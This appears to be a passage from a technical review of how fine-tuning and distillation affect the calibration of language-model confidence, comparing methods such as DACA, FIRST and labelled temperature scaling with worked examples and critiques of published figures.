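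The same reasoning should apply when developers train on replies written by a teacher, a common form of distillation. Replies drawn at random from the teacher's distribution preserve its uncertainty on average. If developers keep only the most probable reply, or only the correct ones, much of that uncertainty is lost. However, Busbridge and colleagues measured calibration on web text, not on answers to questions.

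A fine-tuned teacher passes on its over-confidence to the student. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and DeBERTa-v3-base, a classifier with 86 million parameters, as the student. They tested both on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. The teacher's mean confidence was 74.5% and its accuracy was 44.7%, while the student's mean confidence was 48% and its accuracy was 26.6%.

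They then replaced the teacher's output probabilities with those of a probe. This is a small network that they trained to predict the right answer from the teacher's hidden states at all 28 layers. (They trained both students with weights of 0.7 on imitation and 0.3 on right answers.)

| Source of the probabilities | Source's confidence | Source's accuracy | Student's confidence | Student's accuracy |
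|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 74.5% | 44.7% | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The gap between the student's confidence and accuracy shrank from about 21 points to 6. In both rows, the student's confidence is roughly two thirds of its source's, so most of the improvement seems to come from less confident targets. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, so neither student is much use on these problems. Brown and Russell report only average confidence, so over-confidence on some questions could cancel under-confidence on others.

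The probe learned its calibration from labelled answers, so it does not show that hidden states are a better calibrated source without labels. Brown and Russell also trained a probe without labels, by requiring that exactly one option be true. That probe's student was right 28.5% of the time, but they compared calibration only for the labelled probe.

Under-confidence carries over as well. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, distilled four image classifiers into the same small network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures. They used mixup, which trains the student on blends of two pictures. The teachers had never been trained on such blends. Subtracting accuracy from the reported mean confidence gives:

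| Teacher | Teacher's confidence minus accuracy (points) | Student's confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +4.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.6 |

The most over-confident teacher produced the most over-confident student, and the only clearly under-confident teacher produced the only under-confident student. Imitation should produce this pattern, but the comparison includes only four teachers, and image classifiers may differ from language models.

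Medina and colleagues also varied the distillation temperature, which softens both models' outputs during training and is removed afterwards. Raising it from 2 to 10 lowered the student's confidence with every teacher. This reduced ECE from 5.0 to 3.7 points for the student of ResNet152V2 but raised it from 3.6 to 6.7 for the student of ConvNeXt-Tiny. They nevertheless describe ECE as falling as temperature rises for every teacher.

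Their headline claim of a tenfold reduction in over-confidence relative to ordinary training is unreliable. They report 96.4% accuracy, 98.6% mean confidence and an ECE of 10.7 points for the ordinarily trained student on CIFAR-10, but ECE cannot exceed about 5 points with that accuracy and confidence.

### Correcting the teacher first

If the errors come from the teacher, one can correct its probabilities before the student sees them. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, did this in an early study with Llama models:

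1. Fine-tune a teacher of 13 or 33 billion parameters, and run it on the training text.
2. At each position, keep only the five most probable tokens. They held over 95% of the probability on average, and keeping 5 out of some 50,000 makes the data small enough to store.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the teacher the lowest ECE on labelled validation questions, and soften the five probabilities with it.
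4. Train a student of 7 billion parameters to match the result.

Shum and colleagues compared distillation from a corrected teacher with distillation from an uncorrected teacher and with ordinary fine-tuning, using three model families in four test settings. Averaged over the twelve comparisons, ECE was about 15 points for both the teachers and the ordinarily fine-tuned students, 9.2 for students of uncorrected teachers, and 4.9 for students of corrected teachers. Correcting the teacher lowered the student's ECE in eleven comparisons and left it unchanged in one. It also raised accuracy in all twelve, by 0.3 to 7.4 points.

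Even without the correction, the students usually had a lower ECE than their teachers. They evidently copy imperfectly, and a smaller model may not be able to reproduce the teacher's sharpest distributions. The further drop from 9.2 to 4.9 is still good evidence that the teacher's calibration matters.

The temperature in this study is not the usual kind. Shum and colleagues divide the probabilities by a constant c, instead of the logits, and then apply the softmax:

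p′ᵢ = exp(pᵢ / c) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / c)

Probabilities differ by at most 1, so this formula caps confidence. With five options and c = 0.3, their example value, a token that the teacher gives 100% drops to 87.5%, and no token can get more. If the teacher gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the other three nothing, those two get 52% and 27%, and the other three get 7% each. An ordinary temperature would keep options that had almost no probability close to zero. The cap does little harm when choosing among five uncertain answers. In running text, though, a model is often right to be nearly certain of the next token, such as the end of a long name, and this correction would train the student to be less certain.

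If a pre-trained reference needs a temperature correction, Shum and colleagues' method uses labels, and one could use those labels to correct the fine-tuned model's temperature directly. In that case, the advantage of training is that it can improve the fine-tuned model's answers and its confidence on individual questions.

### Calibration on the student's own outputs

A student can match its teacher perfectly on the training text and still be miscalibrated in use. Suppose the training text consists of correct worked solutions, such as 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and therefore 17 × 24 = 408. After such lines, 98% confidence in the final answer is justified, and the student learns to give it. When the student writes its own solutions, however, it makes a mistake in one attempt out of five. It may write 17 × 4 = 58 and conclude, again with 98% confidence, that the answer is 398. Its accuracy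 is about 80%, but the training text contained no mistakes from which it could learn to lower its confidence.

On-policy distillation addresses this by training on text that the student writes. The teacher only computes the probability of each token in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the example, the teacher would give 58 a very low probability, so the student would learn to avoid the slip. The student's confidence in the last line may not change, because 398 does follow from 340 + 58 and the teacher could also give it 98%. On-policy distillation can improve calibration by making the student more accurate, even if the student stays just as confident after an error.

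The usual loss is also poor at lowering high confidence. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, examined the common version, which estimates KL(q ‖ p) from the tokens that the student happens to write. If the student gave a token probability q and the teacher gives it p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

(1 − q) · log(q / p)

The first factor approaches zero as the student becomes certain. If q is 99% and p is 60%, the derivative is only 0.005. In the main experiment, about 72% of the tokens had a probability above 90%, but they contributed only 2.4% of the total gradient.

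The student occasionally writes the other token, which produces a much larger correction. But with two possible tokens, the derivative averaged over both outcomes is still only 0.04, compared with 0.39 for KL(p ‖ q) in the same situation, so the loss is weakest where an over-confident student most needs correcting.

Cao and colleagues instead treat each written token as a yes-or-no prediction, with the loss

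−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its derivative is q − p, or 0.39 in the example. With this loss, tokens with probabilities above 90% supplied 46.5% of the gradient. A Qwen3-1.7B student trained this way, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, averaged 51.8% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 44.4% when trained with the usual loss. The student's probabilities also became less concentrated at very high values.

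One test measured calibration in final answers on 500 maths problems. Confidence was the share of eight sampled replies to each problem that gave the most common answer. The new loss gave higher accuracy and lower ECE than the usual one. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because eight replies allow only a few confidence values and the teacher was itself a fine-tuned model.

On-policy distillation can also teach a model to estimate its own reliability. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a student assesses how reliable its reasoning is before committing to an answer, and a stronger teacher guides these assessments token by token. This helps only if the teacher's assessments fit what the student knows. If the teacher would answer a question correctly but the student often gets it wrong, the training might encourage overconfidence in the student.

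### When the teacher's prompt contains the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case of this mismatch. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains help such as a worked solution or feedback on earlier attempts. The model had to state its confidence at the end of each reply, for example "Confidence: 0.85", so the training covered these tokens too.

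A teacher can have more information than the student and still train it to give accurate confidence. Suppose the student is right 60% of the time, and a teacher with the solution gives 100% when the student's answer is right and 0% when it is wrong. A student that can't distinguish these cases would learn to give 60%, which is correct. The problem is that the worked solution in the teacher's prompt came with a stated confidence near 100%, which the teacher tends to repeat. The student then learns the confidence stated for the solution instead of one based on its own answer.

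Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that self-distillation makes over-confidence worse. They tested two methods of self-distillation on two models, using science questions and a task of choosing software tools. Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one of the methods, SDFT, raised confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, which reduced the gap from 58.7 to 48.1 points.

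The harm is clearer when confidence is used to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the tool task, SDFT brought Qwen3-8B's mean confidence to 99.6%. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, apparently mostly because nearly all answers now had the same confidence. Olmo-3-7B, however, improved on this measure on the same task.

Their remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces the confidence target. The student attempts each training question several times, a program checks the answers, and the share of correct attempts becomes the confidence the student must state. If it succeeds in five of eight attempts, the target is 62.5%.

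| Model and task | Accuracy, SDFT (%) | Accuracy, new target (%) | ECE, SDFT (points) | ECE, new target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 49.1 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 67.6 | 70.6 | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 45.2 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 17.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 67.6 | 72.1 | 30.4 | 17.7 |

ECE fell substantially and accuracy barely dropped. The remaining error is large, and part of it is under-confidence, since Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions dropped to 38% while its accuracy was 50%. Checking the attempts also requires known answers or a program that can test them. But the result shows that a model can learn what to answer from one source and how confident to be from another. For a fine-tuned model that has surpassed its reference, this is safer than imitating both the reference's answers and its confidence.

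### Restoring calibration without losing accuracy

Calibration-aware fine-tuning applies a similar idea after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the over-confidence to preference collapse, in which preference training teaches the model to put almost all the probability on the favoured reply, and the model then does the same on factual questions. They fine-tune the model again on questions from the subject in which they want it calibrated.

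Xiao and colleagues distinguish two regimes by bounds on the expected calibration error (ECE). In the calibratable regime, this further training restores calibration without lowering performance. If developers keep fine-tuning for better performance, the model enters the non-calibratable regime, where the researchers add a penalty on calibration error to the loss to keep that error low. So the order and amount of training matter, and a model tuned as far as possible for accuracy may be harder to recalibrate.

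The most probable of four options always has at least 25%, which limits how far training can lower a model's confidence without changing its answers. If a model is right on 40% of a group of questions, it can in principle lower its confidence to 40% and keep its answers. If it is right on only 10%, as in the example where a user suggested the answer hydrogen, its confidence must stay at least 15 points too high until training changes some of the answers. Imitating a reference that resists the suggestion would change them, and in this case the change would be an improvement.

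## How good the reference must be, and how borrowing compares with using labels

Borrowed confidence can be wrong for two reasons. The reference may misjudge how often its own answers are right, and the fine-tuned model may be right more or less often than the reference. Take all the questions on which the reference has confidence c, and let A_ref(c) and A_fine(c) be the two models' accuracies on them. If the fine-tuned model copies c, its error is

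c − A_fine(c) = [c − A_ref(c)] + [A_ref(c) − A_fine(c)]

The first bracket is the reference's own miscalibration, and the second is the difference in accuracy. They can add up or cancel, as in these invented cases:

| Copied confidence | Reference right | Fine-tuned model right | Reference's miscalibration (points) | Accuracy difference (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 70% | +10 | −10 | 0 |
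| 70% | 75% | 85% | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| 70% | 60% | 50% | +10 | +10 | +20 |

In the first row, a perfectly calibrated reference would have been worse, because its confidence would have been 60%, while the fine-tuned model is right 70% of the time.

The ECE of the copied confidence is at most the reference's ECE plus the average absolute difference between the two models' accuracies at the same confidence level. So a reference doesn't have to be very good to help a badly over-confident model. If the fine-tuned model starts with an ECE of 20 points, the reference's ECE is 10 and the accuracies differ by 5, perfect copying leaves an ECE of at most 15. With the same reference, a model that starts at 5 could easily end up worse.

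DACA fits questions on which the two models give the same answers, so their accuracy is equal there. Only the reference's miscalibration on those questions then matters, and even a reference that is calibrated overall is usually underconfident on them.

### Borrowing from an unrelated model

OpenAI has not published a pre-trained version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used DACA with three small pre-trained models from other developers as references. The method needs only GPT-4o's probabilities for the answer letters. Their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant, which the softmax cancels. They did the same for DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that is expensive to run. All ECEs are in points, on MedMCQA:

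| Reference | Reference's own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE | DeepSeek-V3's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | – | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

A reference from another family can therefore remove most of the over-confidence. Luo and colleagues conclude that better-calibrated references give lower ECEs. The order of the results is consistent with this, but the effect is small. The reference's own ECE falls by five points from the first reference to the last, while GPT-4o's falls by one and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.4. Gemma-3-12B is also the largest of the three references and probably the most accurate, so its calibration may not be the reason for its slightly better results. The paper also prints 6.990 ± 0.102 both as Qwen2.5-7B's own ECE and as DeepSeek-V3's ECE after correction, which looks like a copying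 error.

The remaining seven points or so may come mainly from the difference in ability. Suppose a small, perfectly calibrated reference is right on 55% of the questions and a large model on 79%. They agree on 60% of the questions and are right on 85% of those. If the reference's mean confidence is 65% where they agree and 40% elsewhere, its overall average is 55%, which matches its accuracy. If the large model's logits are (4, 0, 0, 0) on every question, DACA gives it 65% confidence on each, 14 points below its accuracy. Better calibration of the reference could not fix this, because the reference is already perfectly calibrated.

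### When the reference is poorly calibrated

Pre-training rewards calibrated probabilities for the next token, but borrowing confidence from a reference model requires calibrated probabilities for answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls these next-token calibration and semantic calibration, and describes pre-trained models as somewhat well calibrated in both senses. A reference model can still be poorly calibrated on a particular task or with a particular prompt.

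The prompt matters a lot. When the prompt has no worked examples, He and colleagues found that it helps to write the options as "(A)" instead of "A" and read the letter's probability after the opening bracket. Much of the uncertainty about how the reply should begin then affects the bracket's probability instead of the letter's. In their tests on MMLU, this clearly narrowed the gap in ECE between prompts with and without examples.

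How well a reference is calibrated also depends on the task. The reference for Ministral-3-8B, for example, was poorly calibrated on everyday reasoning questions. In *SupportCal*'s tweet sentiment test, DACA left the six fine-tuned models with ECEs between 13.8 and 21.7. This may be because the references were poorly calibrated on tweets, but the paper doesn't give the references' ECEs, so the agreement filter could also be responsible.

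Unlabelled questions can't show how often a reference is right. The contradictions that Kong and colleagues look for can show that two models are not both calibrated, but not which one is miscalibrated. Checking a reference directly requires labels. With 100 labelled questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is small enough to detect a reference whose confidence is off by 15 points. But a developer with 100 labels could also use them to fit the temperature directly.

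### How borrowing compares with labels

The published comparisons seem to conflict. In the original DACA paper, temperature scaling with labels did no better than DACA on MMLU (9.7 points against DACA's 8.6 for Gemma-3-12B, where lower is better). In the paper on dual alignment, it did much better than DACA on the same benchmark (1.5 against 7.8 for Llama-3.1-8B).

The number of labels is a large part of the explanation. The first study fitted a separate temperature for each subject, using about 27 labels per subject on average, while the second study used 30% of the test questions, or roughly 4,200 labels.

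A simple case shows how much this matters. If all the logits have the form (4, 0, 0, 0), labelled temperature scaling sets the confidence to the share of labelled questions that the model answered correctly. With a true accuracy of 70% and n labels, the standard error of that share is 46/√n points:

| Labels | Roughly the number in | Standard error of the fitted confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
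| 5 | one task in He and colleagues' test | 20 |
| 27 | one MMLU subject's validation set | 9 |
| 1,250 | 30% of MedMCQA's validation set | 1.3 |
| 4,200 | 30% of MMLU's test set | 0.7 |

The reference's probabilities vary much less from question to question than right and wrong answers do, so on a small set, borrowing its confidence is less noisy than fitting to labels. However, the bias in the borrowed confidence doesn't shrink as the set grows. If the borrowed confidence is off by ten points, fitting to about 21 labels is just as accurate. If it is off by five points, matching it takes 84 labels, and if it is off by two, 525. Fewer labels may be enough, because real logits vary between questions, which makes the labelled fit less noisy on average than these figures assume.

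The number of labels doesn't explain everything. In their MathQA tests, the authors of DACA also used 30% of the data, and the two methods were close for most models:

| Fine-tuned model | ECE, DACA (points) | ECE, labels (points) | Brier, DACA | Brier, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.8 | 5.2 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
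| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.216 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.225 | 0.219 |

Using labels gave a clearly lower ECE only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gave a lower Brier score for four of the five models, including Qwen2.5-14B, for which DACA had a much lower ECE. This can happen because labelled temperature scaling picks the temperature that minimises the average −log probability of the right option, which need not be the temperature that gives the lowest ECE. On MedMCQA, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other for all three large models in the main comparison. On some tasks, a good reference can therefore match the results of using well over a thousand labels, but one can't know in advance which tasks.

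### How many labels are enough?

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests this on the model Laya, with test items grouped by kind of decision and number of options. Temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 8.9 points with ten labels per group and 7.8 with 320, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first few dozen labels.

Platt scaling uses a slope and an offset to fit a curve from the model's confidence to its accuracy. It needed more labels than the temperature but ended up much better, overtaking it at 40 labels per group and reaching 4.6 points with 320. On choices among 11 or more options, with all the data, its ECE was 2.9, compared with 6.8 for the temperature. The borrowing methods DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align produce only a temperature in their usual form. In a case like Laya's, a temperature borrowed from even a perfect reference could not get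 the error much below 7.8 points, while a few dozen labels allow a more flexible correction. These results come from one model, and the fitted temperature was unstable in small groups, varying with the items used to fit it by 29% in one small group, compared with 3% in the much larger group of choices among 11 or more options.

Labels have their own weakness when people disagree about the right answer. If 60 of 100 annotators call a tweet neutral and 40 call it negative, a data set with one label per tweet may record only "neutral". *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that temperatures fitted on such labels left a calibration gap relative to the annotators' distribution in all nine configurations tested. The study's language models had at most 340 million parameters, so the size of the gap may differ for large models. A pre-trained reference might reflect disagreement better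 because it has learned from text by many people, but the study did not test that.

### Doing without labels or a reference

The simplest alternative is a fixed temperature. He and colleagues tried 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues had suggested, and called a single temperature for all tasks a strong baseline for Llama-2-Chat 70B. Fitting to the pre-trained model was better on most tasks. The DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align papers do not use a fixed temperature as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from the reference and how much from lowering an over-confident model's confidence by any reasonable amount.

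CAPE, which averages over different orders of the options, has very uneven results. In *SupportCal*, its ECE for Yi-1.5-34B on MedMCQA was 4.6 points, compared with 12.8 for DACA, although DACA was far better on average there. In the dual-alignment paper, CAPE made two of the three models on MMLU slightly worse than no correction. CAPE also has to run the fine-tuned model once per ordering on every question, whereas a temperature needs no extra runs once it is fitted.

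On multiple-choice questions, the model's stated confidence did worse than its uncorrected probabilities. In *SupportCal*, stated confidence had a mean ECE of 38.3 points on MedMCQA and 52.2 on MathQA, compared with 31.9 and 26.4 for the uncorrected probabilities. Averaging five stated confidences reduced these errors to 29.7 and 41.3. On the free-form questions of Tan and colleagues, however, stated confidence did better than the uncorrected probabilities.

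### What a lower ECE leaves unchanged

A temperature can make confidence match accuracy without making it better at separating wrong answers from right ones. With two options, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a temperature doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. AUROC therefore stays the same whether the temperature comes from labels, a reference or a guess.

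With more options the order can change, because temperature affects an answer with one strong rival differently from an answer with several weak ones:

| Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 87.0% | 59.9% |
| (1.8, 0, −6, −6) | 85.8% | 69.1% |

The first answer has higher confidence than the second before the correction and lower confidence after it. Whether this reversal helps depends on which kind of answer is more often right, and fitting the correction does not optimize the ranking. Separating right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires new information about each question, such as the reference's probability for the answer (as in BaseCal) or the model's replies when the options are reordered.

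### Passing doubtful answers to a person

Luo and colleagues suggest that DACA helps a system decide when not to answer. On MedMCQA, they accepted only answers above a confidence threshold, which they varied from about 0.5 to 0.95. Accuracy among the accepted answers was higher with DACA than without correction at every threshold, and the advantage grew as the threshold rose.

To see what such a result means, suppose a hospital accepts answers with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a doctor. The questions have two options each, and the fitted temperature is 2:

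| Answers | Confidence before | Confidence after | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.8% | 95% | 38 |
| 30 | 98% | 88% | 26 |
| 20 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 10 | 73% | 62% | 6 |

Before the correction, the hospital accepts 90 answers, of which 79 are right (88%). Afterwards it accepts 70, of which 64 are right (91%), but the doctor now sees 30 questions instead of 10. The hospital would have got the same result by leaving the confidences alone and raising the threshold to 90%.

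So DACA's result, like BaseCal's on TriviaQA, doesn't show better separation of right from wrong answers. MedMCQA has four options, which allows some change in how answers rank by confidence, but Luo and colleagues don't report how many answers passed each threshold.

Calibration still helps the hospital choose the threshold. If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a doctor's review, an answer is worth accepting when its chance of being wrong is below one in five, which means a confidence of 80% or more. Assuming the doctor is always right, applying this rule to the uncorrected confidences leaves 11 wrong answers and requires 10 reviews, for a total cost equal to 11 × 5 + 10 = 65 reviews. Applying it to the corrected confidences leaves 6 wrong answers and requires 30 reviews, for a total of 6 × 5 + 30 = 60. Without labels or a trustworthy reference, the hospital would not know that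 answers given 88% confidence are right only about 75% of the time.

### How the bins affect the comparison

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose half of a model's answers have 91% confidence and are right 96% of the time, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 84% of the time. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 95% and accuracy is 90%. The ECE is then 5 points, but it would be 10 points if the two groups were in separate bins.

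In the MMLU tests, whether labels or DACA did better depended on how the answers were binned. Besides ordinary ECE, Luo and colleagues report an adaptive version whose bins are meant to hold equal numbers of answers. Labelled temperature scaling had the lower ordinary ECE for at least six of the eleven models, but DACA had the lower adaptive ECE for all six. For Yi-1.5-9B, ordinary ECE was 8.6 with labels and 8.8 with DACA, while adaptive ECE was 13.6 with labels and 11.3 with DACA. The Brier score, which uses no bins, differed by at most 0.003 for these six models, so the fairest reading is that the two methods tied.

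The adaptive figures also have a problem. GPT-4o's uncorrected ECE on MedMCQA was 21.2 points with ordinary bins and 27.6 with adaptive ones. If the model was over-confident in every bin, the two figures should be the same, because each would equal its mean confidence minus its accuracy. One possible cause of the difference is that many answers had almost identical confidence near 100%, so the adaptive bins could not hold equal numbers of answers, and the calculation then gave too much weight to bins with few answers.

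### Using a fitted temperature on another task

A temperature that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. Suppose the fine-tuned model's logits are (4, 0, 0, 0) on every question in two tasks, but it gets 70% of the questions right in the first and 45% in the second. The right temperatures are then 2.06 and 4.45. Using the first temperature on the second task gives 70% confidence, which is 25 points too high. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they applied the temperature fitted to Llama with labels to new sets of questions.

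*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends refitting the confidence for every model and every new data set. It argues that developers already adapt general models to particular domains with small data sets, so refitting at the same time is a normal part of the work. This is reasonable if the domain has labels.

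A reference is most useful when a temperature fitted on one task doesn't carry over to another, because refitting takes only new unlabelled questions and one more run of the reference. The reference doesn't have to be perfect on the new task. If its confidence in the fine-tuned model's answers averages 55% on the second task, the refitted temperature is 3.08, which leaves the model ten points over-confident instead of 25. But if the reference's confidence also stays at 70% on the harder questions, refitting changes nothing, and nobody would notice the over-confidence without labels.
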